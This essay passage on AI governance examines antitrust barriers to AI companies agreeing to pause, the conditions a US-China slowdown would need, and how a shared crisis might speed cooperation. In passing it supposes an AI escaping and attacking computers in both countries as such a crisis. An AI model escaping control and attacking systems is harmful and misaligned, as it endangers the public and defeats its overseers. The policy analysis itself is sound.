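Competition law is an obstacle to agreements between AI companies to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hard on competitors who agree to produce less. A joint pause in training could look like such an agreement, since customers would wait longer for better products.

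Good motives might not be a defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. In its view, if competition makes engineering dangerous, it is up to Congress, not the competitors, to change the rules. AI companies that agreed to slow down because competition makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

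Governments can remove the obstacle that antitrust law poses to coordination. Congress could exempt safety agreements, or order every company to stop, which would make an agreement between them unnecessary. The Defense Production Act already lets the executive branch sponsor some voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would sue. Each company remains free to pause alone, and sharing information about accidents carries much less legal risk than agreeing to limit production. But companies need the government's help to safely make the promise that would matter most, that each will stop if the others do.

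### Which conditions hold in December 2026?

| Condition | Governments | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared belief in the danger | Partly met. Both leaders talk about AI safety, but neither has committed to slowing down | Partly met. Companies warn of catastrophe and keep building |
| Few capable builders | Met for now. Most leading developers are in two countries | Partly met. A few companies lead, but others are only months behind |
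| Cheating that shows before it pays | Unmet. Satellites can find large data centers, but no inspectors check what they do | Unmet. Companies can hide their internal models from each other |
| Terms that leave no party much weaker | Unmet. Washington wants to keep its lead, and Beijing wants to close the gap | Unmet. A company that stops first loses ground |
| Leaders who can bind their companies | Partly met. Washington has improvised powers but no suitable law | Partly met. Executives can stop their own training but not a rival's |
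| Enough time | Unmet at the usual pace of diplomacy | Partly met. A company can stop within days, but a joint pause needs legal cover |

Whether there is enough time to negotiate depends on when AI will be able to do AI research without people. The ABM Treaty talks took two and a half years. If similar talks about AI began now, they would end in mid-2029, after Kokotajlo's median date for such AI. Someone who expects it in 2040 could reasonably conclude that there is enough time. The only condition that governments clearly meet today is the small number of builders, and that number will grow without any change of policy because training keeps getting cheaper.

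The six conditions aren't independent, which makes it more likely that all of them will be met in time. If each had an independent 70% chance, all six would hold only 12% of the time (0.7<sup>6</sup>). But an accident that frightened both governments would probably make it easier for them to accept inspections, pass laws and compromise on terms, all within a few months. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the superpowers agreed to set up a hotline in eight months and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in ten. This link between the conditions is the best reason to think a slowdown is more likely than current diplomacy suggests.

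Frightening events don't always have this effect. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, President Truman responded within months by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb. The difference may be that the missile crisis made both sides afraid of the same thing, whereas the Soviet test made Americans afraid of the Soviets. An AI that escaped and attacked computers in both the US and China might lead the two governments to cooperate, while a sudden Chinese breakthrough would more likely drive them apart. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes each country as already seeing the other as the problem.

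Governments can prepare for the better kind of crisis without depending on it. They can register chips, test inspection equipment and draft the laws that a slowdown would need, and most of this would also help a country that ended up acting alone. They can also start with promises that are easy to keep. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they defined an AI incident there and agreed to report one within a day, each country would have a chance to see whether the other kept its word without having to slow down.
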